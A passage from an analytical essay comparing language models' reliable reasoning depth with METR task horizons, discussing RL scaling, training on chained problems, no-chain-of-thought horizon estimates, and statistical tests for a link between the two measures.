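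These are extrapolations from a model with 4 billion parameters. For the richest logic, the data cover depths of 4 to 14, which is less than two doublings, while an eightfold rise requires three. An eightfold rise from depth 14 would mean reaching depth 112, with about 92,000 updates. The power law may not hold at such depths. An exponential curve fits the same data less well, but under it, going from depth 14 to 28 would take about 86 times as many updates, compared with six times under the power law. Wang and colleagues treat the power law as a description of the range they tested.

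The compute needed to train for greater depth also depends on the shape of the proofs. ScaleLogic caps the number of rules, which keeps its proofs narrow. With "and" rules, its average prompt grows from 1,055 tokens at depth 16 to 1,528 at depth 24, roughly in proportion to depth. In the Prolog test, the number of rules doubles every two to three levels, so the compute needed to train a model to go deeper would probably grow much faster.

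Better training can reduce the number of updates needed. When Wang and colleagues began with shallow problems and made them deeper as the model improved, γ in the richest logic fell from 2.60 to 2.30, so an eightfold rise in depth would take about 120 times the updates instead of 220. Using a larger model made less difference, as Qwen3-8B, with twice the parameters, had exponents from 0.99 to 2.53.

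Sourbut guessed that the computing power developers use for RL on checkable tasks was growing perhaps tenfold a year. If all of it went into deduction and these exponents held, reliable depth would double about every five months in the simplest logic and every 11 months in the richest. This isn't a forecast, because developers use most of that computing power for other things and large models start from a greater depth. But it suggests that increasing RL computing power alone would not easily make depth in rich logics grow as fast as METR's horizons.

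### Practice on linked problems

RL on short problems improves performance on long ones surprisingly little. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked grade-school mathematics problems so that the answer to one supplies a number in the next. For example, a babysitter's earnings in one problem determine the price of a wallet in the next. They trained a small Qwen model with RL, first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. For comparison, they gave another copy the same amount of RL on single problems only.

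With p as the accuracy on single problems, the compounding formula predicts p² for a chain of two. The actual results were lower:

| Training | One problem | Two linked problems | Predicted from p² | Actual divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 68.5% | 0.51 |
| RL on single problems | 86.8% | 37.1% | 75.3% | 0.49 |
| RL on chains of up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 73.9% | 0.79 |

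The two trained copies are about equally good at single problems, but the one that practised on chains is far better at linked pairs. Motwani and colleagues explain this with a second factor, σ, the reliability with which a model keeps track of earlier results. In their model, the chance of still being correct after problem j is

s_j = p × σ_j × s_(j−1)

For a pair, σ is the last column of the table. Training on chains raised it from 0.51 to 0.79, while p rose only from 0.83 to 0.86. Some of the original shortfall may come from the awkward numbers that can result from feeding one answer into the next problem. But that would affect both trained copies equally, so it can't explain the difference between the two copies.

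This matters for the link between depth and horizons because an agent also has to carry results forward. If σ is a general skill, training that raises it could lengthen both deductions and tasks, even if single-step accuracy hardly changes. Some evidence suggests that the skill carries over to other closed-form problems. Training on chains raised the model's score from 22.9% to 47.1% on a set of propositional logic problems it had not been trained on. After RL on single problems, the score was 12.4%.

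Larger models show the same weakness. In *R-Horizon*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) linked problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from the 2025 contest. At that rate, it should solve about 51% of five-problem chains, but it solved only 24.6%. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with RL. Training on single problems raised its accuracy on single problems from the 2024 contest from 48.3% to 57.9%, but its accuracy on linked pairs only from 16.4% to 16.7%. Training on linked pairs raised the two scores to 65.4% and 34.1%.

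The benefit can extend to chains longer than those used in training. On chains of eight problems from MATH500, an easier set, the same model scored 8.4% after RL on single problems and 50.6% after RL on chains of four. RL can also improve long reasoning without lengthening it, since models trained on linked problems wrote shorter answers when they faced several problems and divided their tokens among the problems more sensibly.

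Long chains are hard to train on because a model rarely completes one. A model that gets each step right half the time completes 20 steps in about one attempt in a million, so nearly every group of attempts would contain only failures. Motwani and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that training directly on chains of length H requires a number of attempts that grows exponentially with H, but only polynomially if the chains lengthen gradually during training. In their experiment, training only on chains of five lowered accuracy on such chains from 3.6% to 1.5%.

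Wang and colleagues found a milder effect with logic problems. Training only on the deepest problems still worked, but it was less efficient, with a γ of 2.36 compared with 1.33 for training on gradually deeper problems. Each problem has four candidate conclusions, so even a model that guesses gets a reward a quarter of the time, which may have been enough for learning to begin.

### Task horizons without a chain of thought

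One way to estimate how much of the growth in task horizons depends on written reasoning is to test models without it. Ward, Gould and Woodruff report a joint project by the AI safety group Redwood Research and several other organisations in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, using prompts and output restrictions to stop the models from writing any reasoning before they answered. They then fitted the same type of curve as METR.

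Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon across the 14 models doubled every 373 days. The METR trend that Ward and colleagues cite doubled every 182 days. The two trends separate after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues conclude that most gains since then have come from reasoning that models write out rather than from more reasoning within a single pass.

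The human times used to calculate these horizons vary in quality. Some benchmarks came with recorded times, and for others Ward and colleagues ran small trials with people. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples. The team found about the same doubling time when they used only questions with measured times. As a check, they measured difficulty by the smallest number of tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, needed to solve a question. On that scale the doubling time was 437 days.

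The difference between the two trends is uncertain. The 95% interval for the doubling time without a chain of thought runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes METR's 182 days. Ward and colleagues also point out that having to answer immediately may be unnatural for reasoning models and make them do worse. That would mostly affect recent models, and so exaggerate the gap since GPT-4.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out about 32 months after GPT-4, and its horizon on METR's January 2026 suite was 91 times as long, a rise of 6.5 doublings. The central estimate, a doubling time of 373 days, would account for 2.6 of those doublings, or about sixfold growth. The remaining four or so, about 15-fold growth, would have to come from something that the test without a chain of thought leaves out. With a doubling time of 167 days, less than one doubling would remain.

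The test leaves out more than written reasoning. METR's agents use tools over many turns, while most of Ward and colleagues' questions call for a short answer. Adding agent tasks with many turns hardly changed Ward and colleagues' doubling time, which suggests that the type of task isn't the main reason for the gap. But an agent that can't reason in writing may also use its tools poorly, so the effects of written reasoning and tool use are hard to separate.

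These results provide little direct evidence about deduction. The benchmark areas that Ward and colleagues list are mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use, and questions relevant to AI safety, such as hiding messages in text. Formal deduction isn't among them, and mathematics is the closest. Doubling times for individual areas were fairly similar, ranging from 246 to 387 days. Testing reliable depth with and without a chain of thought on the same 14 models would show whether deduction follows the same pattern.

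### Other explanations for longer horizons

RL on chains of thought can't explain the early part of METR's trend, because the horizon grew about 160-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, before developers released models trained this way. Larger models and more data are the obvious causes of that early growth. They probably still contribute, since horizons measured without a chain of thought have kept growing. RL is a better explanation for the faster growth since 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, but other things changed around the same time.

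Developers also use RL on agent tasks, where a model practises writing programs, running them and reacting to the results. This could lengthen horizons by improving skills that logic problems don't test, such as choosing a tool or noticing a failed command. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' tests on simulated household chores, an RL-trained agent did clearly better than one without explicit planning. If most of the recent growth comes from such practice, horizons could keep rising while reliable depth stays the same. Chain of thought would still matter, because these agents reason between actions, but logic problems would not measure what the training improves.

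Tools can substitute for depth, as GPT-4o's results with a solver showed. Longer context windows may also matter, since an agent working for hours has to keep its instructions and earlier findings available. Guo and colleagues found that shrinking the context window did not change a model's critical depth as long as the window remained much longer than the reasoning. A larger window could therefore help an agent with a long task without improving its performance on a deduction that already fits in the window.

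RL and more computation per answer overlap as explanations, because RL often teaches models to write more, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Developers can also raise token limits without new training, but the Prolog results suggest that this does little unless a model has learned to use the extra tokens.

The ceiling that Guo and colleagues attribute to the network's design would limit how far any training could raise depth. Across four open-weight models, the critical depth d* roughly followed

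d* ≈ 0.314 × √w

where w is the width of the network, the number of values it uses to represent each token. Doubling the depth would then take a network four times as wide, and an eightfold rise would take one 64 times as wide. No developer could sustain that every year, so if the formula held, unaided depth would fall far behind task horizons.

The formula is based on only four models, and wider models usually have more layers and parameters too, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The RL results are also evidence against a fixed ceiling. In the simplest logic, Wang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% accuracy on problems up to depth 96, well beyond the critical depths of 19 to 31 that Guo and colleagues report for much larger models. The tasks differ, and following one rule after another is easier than tracking a row of items through many swaps. But Guo and colleagues'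 training test used only imitation, not RL.

### From logic to agent tasks

RL on deduction would lengthen horizons only if what a model learns from proofs also helps it act. Wang and colleagues tested their trained models only on questions with a single answer. Besides the eight benchmarks, these included two sets of logic puzzles, on which accuracy rose by 9 and 10 points. Motwani and colleagues also found gains on very long texts and on tracing links between random strings. Both tasks resemble the way an agent has to find earlier information. None of these tests requires a model to take an action and react to the result.

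Gains from RL don't reliably carry over to other kinds of tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but didn't help on all other tasks.

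Cheng and colleagues explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. In an idealised version of their model, where execution is perfect, the chance of success on a new problem after RL is

π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S)

Here π₀ is the probability that the original model gives to a set of strategies, S is the set that training favours for problems like this one, and M is the set that would actually work. Suppose a model originally uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and training favours A and B. If A and B both work on the new problem, the model's chance of success rises from 80% to 100%. If only B and C work, it falls from 50% to 37.5%, because the model now uses A more often and has dropped C. If only C works, it falls from 20% to zero.

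Real models fit this theory only partly. When Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions before and after RL, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory suggests. But about one in eight solutions after RL used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies may have been new, or too rare to show up in 16 attempts.

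Motwani and colleagues present stronger evidence that RL can give models new abilities. They gave their models up to 128 attempts at chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training. The model trained on chains solved clearly more of them than the original model did, so RL had done more than make the original's existing solutions more frequent. Cheng and colleagues found that such results depend on the task. On a planning puzzle that Qwen rarely solved, RL raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%, but on most mathematics benchmarks the share fell.

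Training on deduction may reward the wrong strategy for agents. A deduction problem gives every premise in the prompt, so the best approach is to work everything out before answering. But someone debugging a program often does better to run it and read the error message. A model that has practised only on deductions might reason at length about what the program should do and run it too late or not at all. Lu and colleagues saw something similar when they linked web-search tasks. Many of the reasoning models they tested had lost the ability to call tools and did poorly as a result. They did not test the same models before reasoning training, so the cause is uncertain, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that better reasoning automatically makes a better agent.

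Long reasoning also creates a practical problem for agents. By the end of training, Wang and colleagues' model wrote about 5,600 tokens per problem. An agent that wrote as much on each of 50 turns would produce 280,000 tokens, which could fill its context unless the scaffold removed earlier reasoning. An agent has to learn which decisions need long reasoning, and training on problems that all require it gives little practice in telling them apart.

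Researchers could first test the transfer on Wang and colleagues' existing models by giving all five versions in the training comparison the same tools and the same short agent tasks. If the version rewarded for correct answers completed longer tasks than the versions with random or format-only rewards, the gain would have to come from what it learned about deduction. Finding no gain would be harder to interpret, because a 4-billion-parameter model may lack the basic skills to use tools, which would hide most of the benefit of better reasoning. Repeating the experiment with a larger model that already works well as an agent would avoid this problem.

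## The two measures compared on the same models

Few models have both a published step count and a METR horizon. Among those that do, the two measures don't grow in proportion. GPT-5 could add up 18 times as many numbers as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its task horizon was 3.5 times as long. In a different test, Claude Opus 4.5 completed barely more steps than GPT-4o, yet its horizon was 31 times as long.

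### Models with both measurements

The table uses METR's original task suite for every model because METR's estimates differ between suites. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives values for xAI's Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 only on the original suite.

| Model | Released | Test | Steps | Success level | Source of step count | 50% horizon in minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Running sum | 2,176 | 80% | Sinha and colleagues | 138 (68–281) |
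| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Running sum | 384 | 80% | Sinha and colleagues | 109 (48–235) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Running sum | 432 | 80% | Sinha and colleagues | 75 (38–132) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Running sum | 120 | 80% | Sinha and colleagues | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Variables | 53 | 50% | Chapra and colleagues | 56 (28–94) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Grid | 9 | 50% | Chapra and colleagues | 56 (28–94) |
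| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Alliances | 5 | 50% | Chapra and colleagues | 56 (28–94) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Swaps | 27 | 50% | Guo and colleagues | 289 (110–1,268) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Swaps | 22 | 50% | Guo and colleagues | 9 (4–18) |

The lengths for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are calculated from its fitted step accuracies. Gemini's horizon comes from *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post that gives METR's result without an interval. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) confirms that METR tested the model. METR used a preview version from June, and Sinha and colleagues may have used a slightly different one.

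Al-Negheimish and colleagues' Prolog problems would be a better test of deduction, but METR had not measured a horizon for any of the eight models in that study by August 2026. It has measured the related models GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2 Thinking, while the Prolog study used the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and the later Kimi K2.6. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on ScaleLogic, where its accuracy was close to chance by depth 8, but one shared model isn't enough to show whether depth and horizon rise together. METR has also measured DeepSeek-R1, but Sinha and colleagues report its running-sum count only as over 100, so it could rank above or below Gemini.

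### What the running sum measures

The running sum tests execution rather than deduction, because the model has no rules to choose between and no conclusion to search for. The additions could also run in parallel. Adding the numbers in pairs would reduce the lengths in the table to 7 rounds for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9 for both Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 12 for GPT-5.

METR's definition of a long task excludes work that people could easily divide among themselves, such as adding up a long list of numbers. At ten seconds per number, one person would take about six hours to add up 2,176 numbers, but twelve people could do it in half an hour. GPT-5 gets sums of that length right 80% of the time, while its 80% horizon on METR's original suite was less than half an hour.

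Like deductions and agent tasks, the sum requires the model to keep track of a changing state. Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately and found that models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers alone and at adding two numbers alone. Errors built up when the models also had to maintain a total. The count may therefore reflect a skill that long work requires, although Sinha and colleagues consider progress on their task necessary but not sufficient for such work.

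They also tried multiplying a series of two-by-two matrices, which they expected to be harder to do in parallel. The pattern was similar. Even the largest models failed to multiply two matrices without written reasoning, but they managed considerably more with it. This task doesn't measure inference depth either, because matrices can also be multiplied in pairs as long as they stay in order, so a product of 500 matrices needs only nine rounds.

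The counts are imprecise because Sinha and colleagues gave each frontier model only 20 to 50 lists when searching for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. With 20 lists, a model whose true accuracy is 80% has about a 40% chance of scoring at most 70% or at least 90%. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4's 432 and Grok 4's 384 could easily be due to chance. The gap between Gemini and GPT-5 is too wide to be explained that way, since at a constant error rate Gemini would have less than a 2% chance of adding up 2,176 numbers correctly.

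Using few tokens per addition may have helped GPT-5. Sinha and colleagues limited thinking models to 32,000 tokens per turn, or about 15 tokens for each of 2,176 numbers. They say the limit was sufficient, but a model that wrote out every addition at length would reach it after far fewer numbers.

Agents also work over many turns, and a model's single-turn count may not predict its performance across them. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many the model received per turn. Qwen3 32B did poorly with many small turns, while Gemma3 12B did well with very small or very large turns and poorly in between.

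### Growth in opposite directions

If reliable depth and task horizon were proportional, the last two columns of this table would match:

| Models compared | Test | Ratio of step counts | Ratio of horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Running sum | 18 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Running sum | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 and Grok 4 | Running sum | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o | Swaps | 1.2 | 31 |

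The different success levels don't explain the mismatch. If each model's error rate is constant across steps, its 50% length is 3.1 times its 80% length, so converting the running-sum counts to the 50% level doesn't change the ratios between models.

Errors in METR's estimates are also unlikely to explain the first row. GPT-5's horizon would have to be almost 12 hours to be 18 times as long as Gemini's, but METR's interval for it ends at 4.7 hours. Alternatively, Gemini's horizon would have to be less than eight minutes.

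Much of the 18-fold gap between the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 reflects a difference between developers, or between the ways their models write out sums, rather than progress over time. The two models came out about two months apart, so if the gap were all progress, step counts would be doubling in less than two weeks. Claude Sonnet 4 is older than both, yet it could add 3.6 times as many numbers as Gemini.

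If we count rounds instead of additions, depth grew more slowly than the horizon, not faster. GPT-5's 12 rounds are 1.7 times Gemini's seven, which is less than the 3.5-fold difference in horizons. Rounds fit the definition of inference depth, but additions are probably closer to the work the models do when they write out a sum.

The swaps give the clearest case of horizons growing faster. Even with the lower end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 and the upper end for GPT-4o, the models' horizons differ by a factor of six, while their critical depths differ by a factor of 1.2. On the January 2026 suite, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes and GPT-4o about five minutes, a 64-fold difference. DeepSeek-R1 had a critical depth of 29, two more than Opus 4.5, although it came out in January 2025, before any model had reached a one-hour horizon on METR's original suite.

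Guo and colleagues' limit on answer length may have held Opus 4.5 back. Tools are another likely reason for the difference, since METR's agents had them and the models tested for critical depth did not.

### Where the proportional rule fails

Under the compounding model, reliable depth equals c times the task horizon, where c is the number of dependent steps in a minute of human work. The models all attempted nearly the same METR tasks, so c should be the same for all of them. After conversion to the 50% level, the running-sum counts imply a c of about 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 for Grok 4, 18 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 49 for GPT-5.

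If c changes with task length, the rule can fit both the running sums and the swaps only if some longer tasks have fewer steps than shorter ones. To fit the running sums, a 138-minute task would need 18 times as many steps as a 39-minute task. To fit the swaps, a 289-minute task could have only 1.2 times as many steps as a nine-minute task, even though the range from nine to 289 minutes includes the range from 39 to 138.

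It is therefore wrong to assume that a model's error rate on closed-form problems keeps a fixed ratio to its error rate as an agent. That ratio must vary between models in at least one of the two tests. This is plausible if GPT-5's training made it exceptionally good at bookkeeping without improving its other skills as much. GPT-5 seems to fail as an agent mainly because some tasks are beyond it, so making fewer slips would help it little.

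Different recovery rates may also contribute to the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Suppose raw error rates fell equally in both settings between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, and neither model repaired any errors in the swapping task. Even if GPT-4o repaired none of its errors as an agent, Opus 4.5 would have to leave less than 4% of its own unrepaired to account for the gap. The best agent in Duan and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, left 34% unrepaired.

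No single per-step accuracy describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. Its 50% length varies more than tenfold between the three task families, while it has only one task horizon. These lengths depend on Chapra and colleagues' assumption of a constant error rate, but the point at which Claude first went wrong, counted directly, also varies widely. In its failed trials, the first error came on average at step 4 with alliances, step 8 on the grid and step 18 with variables. The last figure understates the difference because it leaves out the many trials with variables that Claude completed.

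The matched data can't test every assumption behind the rule. For example, checking whether errors are independent would take success rates at several lengths, but the table has only one length per model and test.

### How much four rankings can show

A weaker claim is that models with a greater depth also tend to have longer horizons. Only the running sum has enough models to calculate a rank correlation. GPT-5 comes first and Gemini 2.5 Pro last on both measures, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 swap places in the middle. Spearman's rank correlation is

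ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Here the squared differences add up to 2 and n is 4, so ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those rankings would give a correlation of at least 0.8. Two unrelated measures would agree this well about one time in six, and perfectly one time in 24. METR's intervals for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 also overlap widely, and their step counts are close, so the true order of these two models could differ on either measure.

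Adding Claude 3.7 Sonnet or the two models from the swapping task wouldn't help, because their counts come from different tests. A ranking that mixed 53 operations on variables with 432 additions would mostly reflect how hard each kind of operation is.

### Better models are better at nearly everything

Even a strong correlation across many models would be weak evidence of a specific link, because newer models usually have more training, more computing power and better data, which improve most abilities at once. Scores on a poetry translation test would probably correlate with METR's horizons too, but that wouldn't show that skill at translation makes agents better at software.

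Epoch AI measures this general improvement with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Such an index is useful because benchmark scores tend to rise together, as if they had a common factor. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives scores for several models from 2025, including four that are almost equal:

| Model | Epoch's index | 50% horizon in minutes | Numbers added at 80% |
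|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146.2 | 39 | 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.4 | 122 | – |
| o3 | 146.8 | 94 | – |
| Grok 4 | 147.4 | 109 | 384 |

The scores span just over one point, and each has an interval of five to six points. The horizons, from METR's original suite, differ by up to a factor of three. General capability therefore leaves much of the variation in horizons unexplained, and depth could account for some of it.

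Gemini and Grok 4 offer a very small test of this. The index rates them about equally, but Grok 4 could add 3.2 times as many numbers and its horizon was 2.8 times as long, as one would expect if the measures were linked beyond general capability. With only one pair, though, the model that adds more numbers would have the longer horizon half the time even if there were no such link. Gemini's shorter horizon could also reflect weaker programming, which could shorten a model's METR horizon whatever its depth. tdko, who wrote the forum post, found Gemini's horizon worse than expected but noted that the model had never done especially well on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs.

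### Testing for a link beyond general capability

With more models, researchers could remove the effect of general capability statistically. Let D be a model's reliable depth, H its task horizon and G its score on a general index:

log D = a₁ + b₁G + u

log H = a₂ + b₂G + v

The constants a and b come from fitting each line to all the models. The remainders u and v are how far a model's depth and horizon are above or below what its general score predicts. If depth is linked to the horizon in a way the general score doesn't explain, models with more depth than their score predicts should also have longer horizons than it predicts, so u and v should correlate.

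The correlation between the remainders, called a partial correlation, is

r(DH·G) = (r_DH − r_DG × r_HG) / √((1 − r_DG²)(1 − r_HG²))

where each r on the right is the ordinary correlation between two of log D, log H and G. Suppose that depth and horizon both have a correlation of 0.9 with the general index. They would then have a correlation of 0.81 with each other even if nothing else connected them. An observed correlation of 0.8 would give a partial correlation of about −0.05, which is no evidence of a specific link. An observed correlation of 0.9 would give 0.47, which would be a substantial one.

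A study needs about 30 models to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5 at the 5% significance level. METR's original data cover 33 models, but some are no longer publicly available, so nobody can give them a new depth test. The January 2026 suite has estimates for only 14 models. Several versions of one company's model would also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models, because they share much of their training.

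The result also depends on the choice of index. An index that included agent tasks or long deductions would already contain part of what the test is meant to detect, so controlling for it could hide a real link. An imprecise index removes only part of the general improvement and leaves a correlation that looks specific to depth.

Statistical control can also mislead when the variables are strongly correlated, as Al-Negheimish and colleagues found with depth and text length. The two had a correlation of 0.97 in their original Prolog data. A regression on four models' answers attributed nearly all the loss of accuracy to length and found no significant effect of depth. In a separate experiment with several depths per program, both had significant effects of comparable size. An equivalent experiment for horizons would take models with similar general scores but very different depths and measure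 their horizons on the same suite.

Training experiments can separate the causes more directly, because the compared models start out identical. But training on deduction can also raise general ability. Training on Wang and colleagues' logic problems improved results on mathematics and science benchmarks, so a longer horizon after such training would not by itself show that greater depth was responsible. A second copy of the model could serve as a control if it were trained on ordinary mathematics until it reached the same average on those benchmarks. If the copy trained on logic then had both greater depth and a longer horizon than the control, general improvement would be a much less likely explanation.
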